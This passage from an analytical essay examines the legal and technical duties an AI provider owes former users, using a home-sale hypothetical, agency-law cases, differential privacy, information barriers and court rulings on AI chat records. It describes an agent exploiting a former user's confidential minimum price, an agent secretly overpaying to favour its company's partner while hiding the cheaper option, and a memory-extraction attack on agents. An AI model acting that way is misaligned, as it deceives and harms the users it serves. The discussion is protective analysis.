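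Barash reasoned that Klein's bid indicated what the lawsuit was worth, because Klein knew the song's true earnings. Bright Tunes then raised its demand from half of the US royalties to 75% of royalties worldwide, plus the copyright in Harrison's song. The talks failed, and later that year the court found that Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. In April 1978, ABKCO, which had managed Harrison and helped him fight the claim, bought Bright Tunes' rights for $587,000 and replaced it as the plaintiff.

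Owen calculated the infringement damages at $1,599,987 but didn't let ABKCO collect them. He ordered it to hold what it had bought in trust for Harrison, who could have it for $587,000 plus interest. ABKCO would get its money back but lose a profit of about $1 million. The appeals court agreed that ABKCO had breached its duty. It changed only the scope of the trust. It excluded foreign rights that the two sides had settled in the meantime and told Owen to lower the price accordingly.

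Klein's schedules were disclosures, but the Second Circuit didn't rest its decision on them alone. It held that the evidence showed confidential information had passed to Bright Tunes "or, at least, was utilized" in breach of a former agent's duty. Klein admitted that his offers drew partly on what he learned as Harrison's manager. The size of his bid was itself informative because Bright Tunes knew who was making it. An AI agent that advises the buyer to open at $400,000 because of the seller's March remark also uses her secret, even if it never tells the buyer why.

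ABKCO argued that Harrison might not have settled anyway. The court replied that the duty exists to remove any incentive to breach it, so Harrison didn't have to prove that he would otherwise have settled. This matters for the seller, who could hardly prove what the buyer would have offered without the leak.

The ruling is a limited precedent. The court called the facts "unique" and declined to hold managers to the stricter standard for lawyers, who must avoid even the appearance of impropriety. Nobody doubted that ABKCO had been Harrison's agent, but a provider may deny that it was ever the seller's agent. The older rule the court applied also concerned a former agent who competes with the principal, and the provider isn't trying to buy the house. Section 8.05 fills that gap because it covers use for a third party's purposes.

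### What the seller could recover

*Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) explains how the law of loyalty differs from ordinary contract law. DeMott was the Reporter, or chief drafter, for the third Restatement. A principal can make a disloyal agent hand over its gains without proving any loss. If she claims a loss, she only has to show that the misconduct was a substantial factor in the bad result.

One of DeMott's examples closely resembles the seller's case. In 1926, the law professor Warren Seavey bought a house in Lincoln, Nebraska, for $500 more than the minimum price the owner had given her agent. The agent kept the $500, profiting from the owner's minimum without telling Seavey what it was.

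Taking away the agent's gains works well against someone like that, but less well against an AI provider. If the seller's house sells for $400,000, the buyer gains up to $60,000, while the provider gains perhaps another month of the buyer's $20 subscription. Some courts also make a disloyal agent forfeit its pay, but even if the provider had to forfeit the seller's full two years of subscription fees, she would get back $480. To recover more, she would need damages for her own loss, which the substantial-factor test would help her prove, or a statute that fixes a sum for each misuse.

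A former user would also have to find out about the breach. DeMott discusses an English case, *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), in which a sales director secretly tried to divert his employer's main supplier to a company he was setting up. The Court of Appeal held that he had a duty to disclose his own misconduct, because otherwise the company could enforce its rights only if it happened to discover the breach. The director was still working for the company, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover a former user. The reasoning applies at least as strongly to her, since the provider has the logs and she has no records to check.

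### Preferences she never stated

The provider might accept that the $400,000 is confidential but argue that "Prefers a quick sale to the best price" is its own opinion. On a literal reading, Maine's brokerage statute would support that argument, because it protects information "provided by the client." The lawyers' rule would not, because it covers information from any source. A lawyer who concludes from a client's manner that the client will accept a low settlement can't sell that conclusion to the other side.

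Klein's third schedule gave his own estimate of what the song was worth. Harrison had never told him its value, and Klein worked it out from what he had seen as manager. The Second Circuit included the estimate when it weighed whether confidential information had reached Bright Tunes. Disclosing a conclusion drawn from the principal's private affairs can therefore be part of an agent's breach of confidence.

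In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from philosophy. They count inference, along with observation and monitoring, as a way of gaining access to personal information. They also separate weak access, in which a system only acquires the information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. A provider that says no employee read the seller's profile is denying only strong access. But as Register and colleagues point out, an algorithm can use personal information to refuse someone a mortgage without any human involved. The buyer's agent could use the line about a quick sale in the same way.

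Not every conclusion about her should count, though. If she had cut her asking price twice in a month, anyone reading the listing could guess that she was in a hurry. A fair test is whether the provider could have reached the conclusion without her account. If it could, the buyer's agent may work it out from the listing but shouldn't take it from her profile. The Second Circuit cited *Franke v. Wiltschek* (1953) for the rule that a person who learned something in confidence can't use it to compete, even if others could readily get it elsewhere.

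An inference can also be wrong. She may have asked about moving vans for her sister. A wrong inference can still cost her money if the buyer's agent relies on it, so the provider shouldn't escape the duty by showing that the inference was wrong.

### Skill and experience

The provider's best reply is that everyone learns from their work. A broker who has sold 200 houses negotiates better for the next client, and nobody thinks this wrongs the earlier clients. In ABKCO's case, the Second Circuit accepted that a former agent may use general business knowledge and experience, even to compete with the old principal. The Washington chapter likewise allows lawyers to use what they learned from one client to help another, as long as it doesn't harm the first.

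English law is more generous to former employees. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal let a poultry company's former sales manager compete with it using what he knew of its customers, delivery routes and prices. The court held that once a job has ended, the duty protects only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity. A provider might argue that a house seller has no trade secrets. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) defines a trade secret as information that can be used in operating "a business or other enterprise," and selling one's own home is probably neither.

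American agency law generally protects confidential information even if it isn't a trade secret. Potter Anderson's *Triton Constr. Co., Inc. v. E. Shore Elec. Servs., Inc* (2009) summarizes a Delaware case about an employee who could sign contracts for a construction company. He used its confidential information to benefit himself and another contractor. The court found that he had breached his duty of loyalty, even though the information wasn't a trade secret.

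There is also good reason to treat a provider more strictly than the chicken salesman. Courts let former employees keep what is in their heads because people need to earn a living and can't forget on request. A provider can store a customer's facts separately and stop its software from reading them. The provider needs the general lessons from its users' conversations, but it has no comparable need for the seller's price.

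The legal test separates what an agent learned about its trade from what it learned about a person. This distinction is easy to apply to the $400,000 and to skill at writing polite counteroffers, but harder to apply to a model trained on thousands of sales, because every general lesson it learned came from somebody's private affairs.

### How much one person may change the answer

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to measure how much one person's data changes what a system does. It compares what the system does with that data and what it would have done without it. If the two are nearly the same, the system has learned little from that person in particular.

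Let *D* be a set of training data that includes the seller, and *D*′ the same set without her. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair, either way round, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Under differential privacy, one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more protection. To achieve this for a language model, the provider limits how far any one person's data can move the weights in each training step, then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. Practical versions usually also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the e^ε bound fails.

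Suppose the buyer's agent would have a 5% chance of suggesting an opening offer of $400,000 without the seller's data. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so her data could raise that chance to at most about 5.5%. This is close to what the law means by experience, since the advice would be almost the same if she had never used the service.

With ε at 3, the factor is about 20, and 20 times 5% is slightly more than 100%, so this limit rules out nothing. The rule also applies to the chance that the agent doesn't suggest $400,000, which started at 95% and can't fall below about 4.7% (95% divided by the factor). The chance of the damaging advice could therefore rise from 5% to 95.3%. A provider could truthfully advertise such a model as differentially private even though it would give the seller almost no protection.

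| ε | Factor e^ε | A 5% chance could rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

A value of ε means little unless the provider also says how much data the guarantee covers. Google's VaultGemma, a small model released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so someone whose data fills many passages gets a weaker guarantee. If a provider protected each of the seller's 2,400 conversations with an ε of 0.1, the basic guarantee for all of them together would be an ε of 240, which is too high to protect her.

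Privacy losses also add up each time the provider reuses the private data. Thirty calculations at 0.1 each could add up to 3. But if the provider trains a model once at 0.1 and then deletes the data, the buyer can query the model as often as he likes without weakening the guarantee.

Facts that several people share are a more basic problem. If the seller and three relatives all told their agents about the $400,000, their combined limit is 0.4, and the 5% could become 7.5%. If 30 employees of a firm each mention a planned merger, their combined limit is 3, and the model could reveal the merger without exceeding the limit for any one employee. Register and colleagues set group privacy aside as needing its own treatment. The law of confidence handles this case better, because the merger is the firm's secret no matter how many employees know it.

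Differential privacy also permits conclusions about people in general. If a model learns from thousands of sales that owners who have already bought their next home tend to accept less, it can use that against the seller even if she contributed no data. The law permits this too, and a good human broker would do the same.

The measure applies only to what a shared model has learned from many people's data, so it can't excuse looking up a former user's secret in memory. An agent that reads "Would accept $400,000 for the house" from a file is using her secret directly. The measure doesn't cover her adapter either, because the provider trained it on her data alone.

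| What the provider has learned | How to treat it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She would accept $400,000 | Confidence | She told only her own agent |
| "Prefers a quick sale to the best price" | Confidence | The agent inferred it from her private messages |
| Her asking price of $460,000 | Free to use | It is in the public listing |
| Two neighbors who used the agent both accepted 10% less than they asked | Confidence, unless the sale prices are public | Each neighbor's data changes the result a lot |
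| Sellers in her region usually accept a little less than they ask | Experience | It comes from thousands of sales and would be the same without her |
| How to word a counteroffer | Skill | It isn't about her |

### Consent and danger to others

A former user can release the provider from its duty, but ticking a box at sign-up probably isn't enough. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly with the principal and disclose every material fact it should know would affect her judgment. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of transaction she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. DeMott adds that open-ended consent to future disloyalty has no effect. So a clause that lets the provider use her data "to improve services for other customers" wouldn't let it help the buyer bargain against her. The provider would have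 to tell her what it planned to do, and it might not be able to tell her without revealing the buyer's plans.

Danger to others is a harder exception. Model Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. California's Supreme Court went further in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) and held that a therapist who finds, or should find, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

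AI providers now face the same problem. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the shooter had then opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't raised the alarm. The ban made the shooter a former user, at least of that account. A duty of confidence that forbade any warning after a ban would prevent warnings in the cases where they matter most.

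A broad duty to report would also cause harm. If a provider with 100 million users wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would report 10,000 harmless people to the police, many of them probably novelists or people in distress. The lawyers' standard seems about right for AI providers too. It requires a serious and specific threat, and the provider should disclose only what someone needs to prevent the harm. Nothing in the seller's account comes close to meeting that standard.

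### When a court wants the conversations

A duty of confidence stops a provider from volunteering information, but it usually doesn't let the provider refuse a court order. Rule 1.6 allows even lawyers to comply with one. To keep a conversation out of court, a person generally needs a privilege, and American judges disagree about whether chats with AI can be privileged.

In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), the judge denied privilege to a defendant's chats with Claude and found that he had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that Claude's users accept a privacy policy under which Anthropic collects their prompts and may disclose personal data to others. The judge also wrote that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship." The FBI had found the roughly 31 documents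 containing the chats in a search of the defendant's home, so deleting Anthropic's copies wouldn't have helped him. A search could also turn up the seller's own archive.

Other courts have protected such chats under the work-product doctrine, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself. The protection ends only if a person discloses the material to an opponent or in a way that is likely to get it to one. According to the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*, the judge reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons," so using one wasn't that kind of disclosure.

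The Texas Business Court took the same side in June, after its judge had privately read the disputed conversations. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) notes that the court expressly disagreed with the federal court that had ruled the other way. The protection wasn't complete, since the plaintiff still had to say which documents from the case had gone into ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026). That article counts four rulings on these questions in about four months.

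None of these decisions would protect the March conversation, because the seller wasn't preparing for a lawsuit when she talked about her price. If the buyer later sued her over a leaking roof, his lawyers could ask for any relevant chats that still existed. This is the strongest reason for erasing the conversation rather than just keeping quiet about it, unless a dispute already requires the provider to keep the records.

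The judge in *Heppner* decided what prosecutors could use as evidence, not what Anthropic could do with the chats, so the ruling doesn't support an argument a provider might make that users who expect no confidentiality are owed none. Courts can order a bank to produce a customer's statements, but the bank still can't show them to her employer.

On December 3, 2026, California federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs in lawsuits against OpenAI by victims, their families and the British Columbia government. OpenAI had asked her to keep the logs sealed, The Canadian Press reports. Corley called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material, and she approved only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. She set the release for December 8, except for the logs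 about weapons and explosives.

OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, but it failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. Corley found the company's reference to British Columbia's privacy law too vague, and noted that no person or body from the province had claimed a privacy interest. The shooter was dead and couldn't have claimed one.

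The public interest in those logs was exceptional, and a judge would probably give more weight to the privacy of an ordinary seller. But the seller can't object to a demand she never hears about, and once she has closed her account the provider may have no way to reach her. A provider that keeps any of her records should offer to keep an address for legal notices and, unless the law forbids it, tell her about a demand before complying. It should also ask the court to protect particular passages instead of the whole file.

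## Serving a new principal whose interests oppose the former user's

Few former users will have a court demand their records. A former user selling her house is more likely to lose money because the buyer uses the same provider. The provider then owes the buyer good advice about the house, even though the seller once told it the lowest price she would accept.

Her old profile could work against her in three ways:

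- The provider serves the buyer through a separate account, and her information leaks into it.
- Her profile passes to someone else, such as a brother who takes over an account they shared.
- The provider uses the profile on her, for example to time an offer from a company that buys houses for cash.

Keeping accounts apart solves only the buyer's case. The brother and the provider already have the profile.

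### What the secret is worth

The asking price is $460,000, but suppose the buyer would pay at most $450,000. Any price between $400,000 and $450,000 suits both of them better than no sale, so they are bargaining over $50,000. If the seller gets a share *s* of that, the price is

$400,000 + *s* × $50,000.

If the seller would accept $400,000 and the buyer would pay $450,000, an even split of the $50,000 difference gives a price of $425,000. A buyer's agent that knows the seller's minimum can offer $401,000, which leaves her $1,000, or 2% of the difference. The leak costs her $24,000 compared with an even split.

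Without the secret, the agent would have good reason not to bid so low, because the buyer might lose the house. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that she would accept $401,000 and an 80% chance that she would accept $425,000. Measured against the most he would pay, the buyer saves $49,000 at the lower price and $25,000 at the higher one. On average, the two bids are worth

0.3 × $49,000 = $14,700 and 0.8 × $25,000 = $20,000,

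so the agent recommends $425,000. Once it knows her limit, the lower bid is nearly safe and worth almost $49,000.

The seller loses the money even if the agent never tells the buyer her minimum. She might reject the offer out of annoyance, another bidder might appear, or she might have bargained badly without any leak. But if she would otherwise have settled for $420,000, the leak costs her $19,000.

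A filter that searched the buyer's chat for "$400,000" would miss this. Computer security has a better test, called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Let *A*(*b*, *m*) be the probabilities of the different things the agent might advise, where *b* is everything it may properly use and *m* is the seller's private minimum. The provider has kept the two users apart if

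*A*(*b*, *m*) = *A*(*b*, *m*′) for any two minimums *m* and *m*′.

An auditor can check this with test accounts by changing the stored minimum from $400,000 to $430,000, asking the buyer's agent the same question many times, and comparing the answers. In differential privacy terms, the equation requires an ε of 0. A provider can meet that standard for stored memories, but probably not for a model it has trained on her conversations.

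### The procedure for lawyers

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a law firm that receives a new case works through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether it once represented the other side.
2. It decides whether the new matter is the same as the old one or "substantially related" to it.
3. It decides whether the new client's interests are materially adverse to the former client's.
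4. If they are, Rule 1.9(a) requires it to get the former client's informed consent in writing or turn the work down.
5. In some cases Rule 1.10 lets the firm take the work without consent if it screens off the lawyer who has the conflict.

The home sale quickly reaches the fourth step. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Risk management duties owed to former clients* explains that California treats matters as substantially related if there is a substantial risk of breaching a duty to the former client, and it gives matters involving the same transaction as an example. Servais points out, in a summary of the bar association's opinion on the phrase "materially adverse," that the rules don't define it, but it clearly covers two people bargaining over a price.

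A learned profile makes the second step harder. A firm that handled the seller's divorce would know little that could help a car dealer bargain with her. But knowing from her profile that she prefers a quick sale to the best price might help the dealer, and almost anyone else who negotiates with her. If the test depended on what the provider knew, nearly every dispute she ever had would count as related to her old account.

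Epstein Becker Green's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule* (2023) lists the conditions for screening: the firm must screen the lawyer in time, pay that lawyer no part of the fee, promptly send the former client a written description of the screen, and certify that it is complying. But screening covers only conflicts that a lawyer brings from an earlier firm, so a firm can't use it to act against its own former client. By analogy, a provider that had itself served the seller would need her consent before it could help the buyer.

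That rule is practical for law firms because they have few clients. A provider with 100 million users would have to turn people away constantly, and it would seldom know whom to ask.

Estate agents have a more workable arrangement. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* quotes the English-law rule that an estate agent's contract lets it act for competing sellers and keep each one's information confidential. The rule comes from *Kelly v Cooper* (1992), in which the Privy Council sided with agents who hadn't told a seller in Bermuda that his buyer was also buying the house next door. Competing sellers are not in the same position as a buyer and seller of one house, but anyone who hires an estate agent, or subscribes to an AI agent, knows that it has other customers.

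### Prince Jefri's accountants

English law has no general bar on acting against a former client. Its courts look at the risk to the client's confidential information, and the leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998).

Since 1983 the accounting firm KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's reserves. From 1996 to 1998 it also helped Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother, with a major lawsuit. Some 168 of its people worked for him, for fees of about £4.6 million, and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. That work ended by mid-May 1998. In July the agency asked KPMG to trace large transfers out of its funds, and it soon became clear that the job was partly aimed at the prince.

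KPMG's partners concluded that they had no conflict, because the prince had stopped being a client more than two months before. They didn't tell him about the new work. A provider could easily reason the same way about a closed account.

The House of Lords ordered KPMG to stop the new team's work despite the precautions it had taken. KPMG had kept anyone who had the prince's confidential information off the team, and had given the team separate file servers and a restricted room in another building. It had also deleted every electronic record of the old project from its own servers, and its solicitors held the paper files.

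Under Lord Millett's test, the former client must first show that the firm has his confidential information and that it may be relevant to a matter in which the new client's interests oppose his. The firm must then satisfy the court that there is no risk of disclosure. The case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* adds that the risk must be real but need not be substantial. Lord Hope went beyond disclosure, saying that a solicitor must ensure that the former client is not put at risk that the information "may be used against him in any circumstances." He also thought courts should act early, since it may be very hard to prove afterward how a secret got out. The seller would also find this hard to prove.

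KPMG's information barrier was inadequate mainly because staff who remembered where the prince kept his money could reveal it by accident. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes a description of the firm as "very experienced in the erection and operation of information barriers", but KPMG had set up this barrier for a single job, within a department whose staff were used to working together.

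A model trained on the seller's conversations is the closest thing an AI provider has to staff memory. If the provider has not trained a model on them, it can remove her information by deleting her files and their copies. KPMG could not do this, because its staff would still remember what they had learned. If the provider has trained a model on them, its position is much closer to KPMG's.

Later judges have been somewhat more flexible. In *Young v Robson Rhodes*, two accounting firms planned to merge while one was helping people sue the other. Mr Justice Laddie (1999) cared more about whether a barrier would work than about when the firms had built it, and he set out the required barrier in a schedule to his order. In 2022 the High Court let the law firm Simmons & Simmons act against a former client, the Bank of London. CMS's *High Court refuses to restrain city firm from acting against former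 client* calls such cases "notoriously difficult for solicitors to win," so a provider shouldn't take too much encouragement from one victory. Still, a permanent barrier that can be shown to work has a fair chance under the English test, whereas the American rule would require the seller's consent however good the barrier was.

### Whether software can do better

People keep clients' secrets partly because they could lose money or their jobs if they don't, but such penalties don't deter a program. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore look to software engineering. Programs run separately and share no memory unless someone connects them. They exchange information through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what one program may send another and what it will get back. A language model can use only the tools its surrounding software provides.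 Desai and Riedl conclude that this architecture addresses several concerns about AI agents in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's methods for disciplining a human agent.

Their examples are mostly about shopping. In one, an agent tries to buy a $24 million book and the bank declines the card. They don't discuss two customers of one provider with opposed interests, and they leave conflicts of interest as an open question. They do suggest that companies may have to build walls between services. But the argument also applies to the home sale. If the buyer's agent has no connection to the seller's memory store, it can't look up her price, however useful the figure would be to the buyer.

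According to the trade magazine Building, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, once said that an effective information barrier between people needs physically separate departments with separate dining arrangements, continuing education, strict procedures for crossing the barrier, monitoring, and discipline for breaches. Software doesn't need separate dining arrangements, which limit gossip between people, and some of the other safeguards apply to software better than others.

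| Safeguard between people | Counterpart in software | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the list of former clients | Matching the address of the house | Well, while a record exists |
| The former client's informed consent | Asking the seller about this buyer | Badly, because the question reveals his interest in the house |
| Denying access to files and colleagues | Separate memory stores, search indexes and encryption keys | Very well |
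| No share of the fee | None, since the company keeps the buyer's subscription | Not at all |
| Written notice to the former client | A description of the barrier, sent to everyone who leaves | Partly, since it can't mention the buyer |
| Certificates and monitoring | Access logs and repeated tests | Well, if an outsider can inspect them |
| Education and discipline | Training and penalties for the provider's staff | Only for the people |

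Spahn (2022), in *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*, observes that a proper screen must deny the screened lawyer access to the firm's files. But if the lawyer who served a client leaves, Rule 1.10(b)(2) lets the firm represent that client's opponent as long as no remaining lawyer has the client's material confidences, even if the firm still has the client's files. Spahn calls this exclusive focus on lawyers inexplicable. It would make no sense for an AI provider, because almost everything the provider knows about a former user is in its files.

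### Evidence of leaks

The code that keeps users' information separate can have bugs. Ding and colleagues warn that private memory can leak across users or sessions when a system doesn't enforce scope, their term for who may use an item and for what. They want an item's scope never to widen as software copies, summarizes and retrieves it. An agent that forgets everything after each task meets that condition automatically, but a persistent agent has to enforce it at every step, and a summary can easily lose the label identifying whose information it contains.

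*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack on two agents, one for health records and one for online shopping, that were designed to pool past users' requests as examples for later tasks. Each agent had 200 requests in memory. Using 30 prompts written to extract them, the attack recovered 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. This is a strong reason not to pool users' memories, but because these agents had no barrier between users, it doesn't show how often a barrier fails.

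In March 2023, the barrier between ChatGPT users' data failed. A bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to store recent data let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The programs were separate, as Desai and Riedl describe, and no AI agent disobeyed anyone, but the connection between the programs sometimes returned the wrong person's data.

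The two examples suggest that software fails differently from people. A caching bug can expose thousands of customers before anyone notices, whereas a careless accountant tells one colleague about one client. But we can't use these examples to estimate the leakage rate of a modern assistant that stores each user's memory separately.

Memory search could make such a bug particularly harmful because it returns the passages most relevant to a question. Suppose the provider keeps all its users' passages in one index and relies on a filter to limit each search to the right account. If a programmer leaves out the filter and the buyer asks how low the owner of the house might go, the software will return the closest match in the whole index, which may well be her March remark.

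It is safer to give each user a separate index and encrypt each store with its own key. A missing filter then produces an error instead of the former user's price. The provider should also keep caches, background summaries and shared adapters from crossing accounts.

Agents with broad control of a computer are a harder problem. Desai and Riedl note that OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, can issue any command a human user could, so it can get around barriers that depend on the agent not knowing about other tools. If the seller and buyer shared a computer, separate accounts with the provider would offer little protection. On the provider's own servers, neither agent should be able to reach the other's files from a command line.

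### Checking for conflicts after erasure

A law firm can check for conflicts because it keeps records of its clients. If the provider has erased everything about the seller, it has nothing to check the buyer's request against.

Once every copy of the seller's data is gone, and no model has learned from it, the provider has no secret to protect from the buyer. A lawyer would still have a conflict, because a lawyer's duty to a former client covers more than secrets. Under the comments to Minnesota's rule, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer can't try to cancel a contract for a new client after drafting it for the old one. An AI agent could end up in a similar position if it had written the seller's description of the roof and later helped the buyer argue that the description was false. But if nothing from the seller's account remains, barring the buyer's agent would do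 little for her, because it has no more advantage over her than another company's agent would.

The difficult period comes before erasure is complete. Under the schedule for the seller, backups may survive for 60 days, and the provider may keep action logs until the deadline for legal claims passes. A conflict check is useful for as long as any of this data could reach another agent.

The provider could keep a minimal conflict register with a code for the house, the word "seller" and an expiry date, but not her name or the $400,000. Someone could too easily guess the address behind an ordinary hash, so the provider should compute the code with a secret key and store the key in a separate service. When another user asks for help with that house, the service can send the request to a more tightly isolated agent without telling the agent why.

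Lawyers already practice similar restraint with people who consult them but may never hire them. According to The Law for Lawyers Today's *ABA delivers guidance on reasonable measures* (2024), a firm can rely on a screen in such a case only if it took reasonable measures to avoid learning more disqualifying information than it needed to decide whether to accept the client. A register should likewise contain only the information it needs.

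Even a coded entry is personal data if the provider can connect it to her address. A European provider would have to explain why it still needs the entry after she has asked for erasure. Protecting her from the remaining copies is a good reason, but only while copies remain, so the entry should expire when the last one is gone. She should also be able to refuse the entry, because some people would prefer a slightly higher risk of a leak to any record that they had been a customer.

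### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the register finds a match and the buyer's agent declines to advise on the house. The buyer then asks about the house next door, and the agent advises him. He can now guess that the provider holds information about the first seller.

Say that one in ten sellers has told the provider's agent a minimum price. If the agent refuses only in those cases, a refusal makes the buyer certain that this seller did. The provider could hide the signal by also refusing a random share *q* of the other cases. The probability that a refusal reflects a real secret would then be

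0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*).

To bring it down to 20%, the provider would have to refuse 44% of the buyers who had no conflict, and those buyers would soon find another assistant. Vaguer wording doesn't help, since the buyer learns from the refusal itself. Anyone could also enter one address after another and compile a list of former users who are selling their homes.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that AI agents should have fiduciary duties, and that they should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse service because of it. These options make sense when the conflict involves an advertiser, because the user ought to know about the advertiser. When the conflict is between two users, telling one about it exposes the other, and so does explaining a refusal, so only eliminating the conflict protects both.

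### What the buyer is entitled to

The buyer pays for an agent that works for him, and he might object if it withholds the most useful fact its provider has. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal for AI agents, partly because one user's interests may conflict with another's. It notes that companies building agents will have to decide what to do when their customers' agents compete. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) puts more weight on loyalty and proposes training an agent to be loyal to its principal except when that would break the law.

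The home sale doesn't require a choice between these views. A loyal agent works hard with the information it may properly use, and it was never entitled to her secret. In the KPMG case, the Brunei agency itself accepted that it couldn't require the firm to use the prince's confidential information for its benefit. Section 8.11 of the Restatement of agency law similarly requires an agent to tell its principal important facts unless doing so would violate a duty to someone else.

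The agency's complaints about disruption were stronger. It said that few firms could take over such a large investigation, and it didn't want to share its own secrets with another firm. A buyer halfway through a purchase could say much the same about having to switch assistants. That disruption counts against refusal as a remedy, but it doesn't give him any claim to her price.

An agent that knows the secret and tries not to use it may also serve the buyer badly. Illinois Courts (2019) recognize that a lawyer's continuing duties to a former client can threaten the present client's interests. An AI agent trying to ignore the $400,000 might avoid any bid near it and suggest $430,000 instead. The buyer would then pay $5,000 more than under the even split, so he would be better off with an agent that never had the figure.

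A fair standard is the advice the buyer would get from an equally capable agent at a company the seller had never used. He has reason to accept that standard, because the provider also knows he would pay $450,000. If the seller's new agent came from the same provider and could read his account, it would tell her to hold out for $449,000.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it does for the seller | What it costs the buyer | Main weakness |
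|---|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | Keeps her memories out of his agent's reach | Nothing | She can't check it, and it doesn't undo training |
| Minimal conflict register | Identifies requests that need extra care | Very little | It is another record of her |
| Neutral refusal | Keeps the agent out of the negotiation | The agent's help | The refusal is itself a clue |
| Fresh agent, with an empty memory and no adapter | Removes anything that leaked in earlier | His agent's knowledge of him, unless he supplies it again | It doesn't undo training in the shared model |

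Strict separation should be the rule for every user from the start, not only after someone notices a conflict. The buyer's agent then behaves the same whether or not the seller was once a customer, so its behavior doesn't reveal which is true. This rule also avoids KPMG's mistake of building an information barrier for a single job.

The register is worth keeping only while some of her data survives. If the provider discovers that her information has already reached the buyer's agent, it should switch to a fresh agent, since telling the current one to disregard the information would be unreliable. It should also tell her about the leak while she can still reject the offer. Refusing to serve the buyer makes sense only when the provider can't supply a clean agent, for instance because it trained its only model on her conversations and tests show that the model outputs the figure.

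### When someone else takes over the profile

Suppose the seller's brother owns half the house and the two of them shared one account. She stops using the account, he keeps it, and they fall out over how to divide the money. His agent can read everything she told it, and a barrier between accounts won't protect her because there is only one account.

Under Minnesota's comments, a lawyer who has represented several clients in a matter can't represent one of them against the others in the same or a substantially related matter once they are in dispute, unless all of them give informed consent. An AI provider could follow the same rule by giving the brother a new agent and transferring only what belongs to him.

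Sorting the material is the hard part. He has as much right as she does to the listing and the broker's messages. He may also have read her March remark when she typed it, and a lawyer's joint clients generally can't expect secrecy from each other about their shared matter. But the profile line about a quick sale describes her alone, and he may never have seen it. The provider should remove lines like that, along with any adapter trained on her messages. If it can't tell whose preference a line records, it should remove the line too, since the brother can easily state his own preferences again.

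The same problem arises when an employer gives a departing worker's agent to a successor, though the employer has its own claim to some of the records.

### When the provider uses the profile on her

The party with opposing interests may be the provider. Riedl and Desai describe an "agentic loyalty problem," in which an agent serves the company that deploys it instead of the user. In their example, an agent finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the company has a deal with the more expensive shop. The user gets the item within budget and never learns about the lower price. The company can arrange this through its standing instructions, which the model generally puts ahead of the user's.

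After the seller leaves, the provider can no longer steer her through an agent, but it may still have her profile and email address. Suppose the provider has a partner that buys houses for cash. A week after a sale falls through, she gets a message offering $401,000 and completion within ten days. The offer suits someone who prefers a quick sale to the best price, and she accepts. She loses the same $24,000, although no other user was involved.

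Erickson would forbid an AI fiduciary to share, sell or otherwise exploit a user's information in ways that harm the user. A stricter and simpler rule would be better for a former user. The provider should not use her profile to decide whether or when to contact her, or what to offer her. If the rule forbade only harmful uses, the provider could always argue that a quick sale was what she wanted. In Europe, she can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the provider must then stop using her data for it.

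The provider can still send everyone who left in March the same discount, and it may need to contact her about a legal demand or a leak. The noninterference test also applies here. The provider hasn't used her profile against her if she would have received the same message, at the same time and with the same price, had the profile been empty.

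## When the provider closes, the company is sold or the agent is reassigned

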